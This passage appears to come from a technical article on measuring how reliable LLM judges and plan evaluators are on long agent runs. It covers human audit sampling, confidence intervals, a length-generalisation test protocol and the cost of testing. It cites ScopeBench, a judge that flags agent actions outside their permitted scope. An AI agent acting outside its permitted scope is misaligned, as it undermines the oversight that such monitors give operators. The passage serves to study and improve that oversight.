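The judge's verdicts on the uncovered runs don't narrow the interval. If the judge accepts most of them, the agent may have done well or the judge may be lenient with such runs, and more verdicts wouldn't show which. If every delivery has 50 actions and the validation horizon is 10, the interval runs from 0% to 100%.

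Other evidence can narrow the interval. Suppose engineers know from complaints and returned parcels that between 10% and 60% of the uncovered deliveries succeeded. In the example, the interval would then run from 46.5% to 56.5%. But they would need a good reason for those limits, because the interval depends on them.

### Checking a random sample by hand

The engineers can estimate the true success rate by having people check a random sample of the long deliveries. Suppose the judge accepts 350 of 1,000 long deliveries, and people check 100 of the 1,000 at random. They find that the judge wrongly rejected 20 and wrongly accepted 5. The judge therefore underestimated the success rate in the sample by 15 percentage points, so the engineers add 15 points to the overall 35% and estimate that 50% of the deliveries succeeded.

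The estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, because the sample measures the judge's error on these runs. If people check some kinds of run more often than others, each checked run needs a weight inversely proportional to its chance of selection. The method fails if people choose which runs to check by convenience, for example by skipping the longest ones.

In this example, the 95% margin of error is about 9 percentage points. It would also be about 9 if the engineers ignored the judge and used the success rate among the 100 checked runs. They could reduce it to about 8 by using the sample to estimate how often accepted and rejected runs succeed, instead of treating each verdict as correct. The judge therefore saves little human work here.

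Ameur and colleagues compared this approach with a correction that used separate error rates for 48 groups of runs, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. With 600 labelled runs for calibration, only 21% of the new runs fell into groups with enough labels, and the average error in the success rate was 18.8 percentage points. With 4,800 labelled runs, the error was still 7.7 points. Checking a random 12% of the new runs reduced the error to about 2 points.

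These results come from a semi-synthetic benchmark, and Ameur and colleagues acknowledge that the method still needs testing with live judges on real agents' runs. Li's simulated audits combined real verdicts and expert labels from AgentRewardBench to estimate the difference between two agents' success rates. With 80 labelled tasks, the 95% intervals contained the expert-labelled difference 94% of the time, compared with 77% for intervals from the judge alone. Adding the judge's verdicts made the intervals only 13% narrower than those from human labels alone, and 5% narrower in the study of coding agents.

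*ScopeBench* (2026) used a similar audit on long runs, with a judge that looks for actions outside an agent's permitted scope. On an earlier dataset, the judge's specificity was 65%. An expert then labelled 100 of the new runs, 50 that the judge had flagged and 50 that it had passed. After adjusting for how often the judge flagged runs, the paper estimates a specificity of 90.5%, which it uses in place of the earlier figure. The expert found no violations in the 50 passed runs, but by the standard formula, up to 7% of all passed runs could still contain one.

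Audits also depend on accurate human labels. In AgentRewardBench, two experts agreed on 89% of the test runs that both labelled. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that mistakes in human labels carry over into estimates of a judge's error rates, so the engineers may need two people to check some runs independently.

Engineers can correct a judge by auditing finished runs, but to correct an evaluator that predicts outcomes before the robot moves, they have to carry out some of the plans.

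### A test protocol

Suppose the engineers trained an evaluator on plans of up to 10 actions and want to use its scores for 50-action plans. They could test it as follows:

1. Choose the version of the evaluator using plans of 11 to 20 actions, and set aside plans of 30, 40 and 50 actions for the final test.
2. Keep the building, the number of desks and the version of the robot the same while the plans get longer. Then vary each of these at a fixed length, as Sarrof and colleagues did with objects.
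3. Let the planner choose the test plans, with the same evaluator and the same number of candidates as in normal use. Add some randomly chosen plans of the same lengths for comparison.
4. Carry out the plans. At each length, measure how close the scores are to the truth and, separately, how often they put two plans in the right order. Include pairs in which one plan is short and the other is long.
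5. Give the number of plans and a confidence interval for every length, and repeat the test for several training runs.

Step 1 uses plans longer than the training plans, as in the growing validation sets of Gros and colleagues, because accuracy at familiar lengths does not reliably predict accuracy at longer ones. *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026) chose versions of small transformers by their accuracy at length 51, the training length, and tested them on sequences of up to 511 symbols. They stayed accurate on one task, but on another, which they had also learned up to length 51, their accuracy fell close to chance. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) reports a similar problem with a language task, where nearly all models scored above 99% on ordinary validation data but between 10% and 70% on a test of generalisation.

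Testers have to choose a version of the evaluator without using the longest plans, because accuracy on those plans can depend heavily on luck. In *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), transformers learned an addition task on inputs of up to length 16. Their accuracy at those lengths was stable, but at lengths 17 to 32 it fluctuated during training and varied between runs on identical data. Someone who picked the point in training with the highest accuracy on the longer inputs would report an unusually good result. For example, if 20 versions of an evaluator are all right 60% of the time, the best will score about 73% on a test of 50 plans.

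If researchers choose a version of the evaluator by its scores on 50-action plans, new 50-action plans would still measure that version fairly, but they would no longer show how an evaluator does at lengths that weren't used to select it. *Attending to Memory Writes Reduces Seed Variability in Recurrent Length Generalization* (2026) does not use scores on longer inputs to choose a version. It tests on 1,024 new sequences at each of five lengths and reports every training run separately.

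The random plans in step 3 show how much of the error comes from the search, which tends to pick plans that the evaluator scores too highly.

The pairs in step 4 should include some plans with nearly equal true times, because an evaluator that ranks a whole set well may still be unable to compare two similar options. Li's judges ranked the 35 coding agents fairly well, with rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.79. But for one pair of successive versions, the tests showed a drop of 0.4 percentage points, while two of the judges' scores showed gains of 8 and 10 points.

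The confidence intervals in step 5 prevent small tests from looking more conclusive than they are. If a judge gives the right verdict on all ten 50-action deliveries in a test, its error rate could still be as high as 31%. The engineers should also fix the number of deliveries in advance. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits in which someone recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. The intervals contained the true value at every check in only about half the audits. Intervals designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but were wider.

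### Cost and late outcomes

Long tests take much more time because each run is longer and fewer runs succeed. To measure a judge's sensitivity to within 10 percentage points, the engineers need up to 96 successful deliveries. If 33% of 50-action deliveries succeed and each takes an hour, they need about 290 deliveries, or seven 40-hour weeks with one robot. If 11% of 100-action deliveries succeed and each takes two hours, they need about 900 deliveries, or 45 weeks.

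Using deliveries the robot already makes in its normal work reduces this effort, since people only have to check the results. People could also make some deliveries themselves to add successes, but their records might look different from the robot's.

Some outcomes come too late to be useful. Suppose an evaluator scores year-long maintenance plans by how many breakdowns they prevent, but the engineers have to choose a plan this month. They could use an early sign, such as the number of faults in the first month. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* examines when early scores can stand in for later outcomes, and shows that a judge can distort a comparison between two options if its error rates differ between them. To check that the early sign predicts the final outcome, the engineers would also need records of both from earlier year-long plans. If there are none, people can't audit the result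 either, because the final outcome hasn't happened yet.
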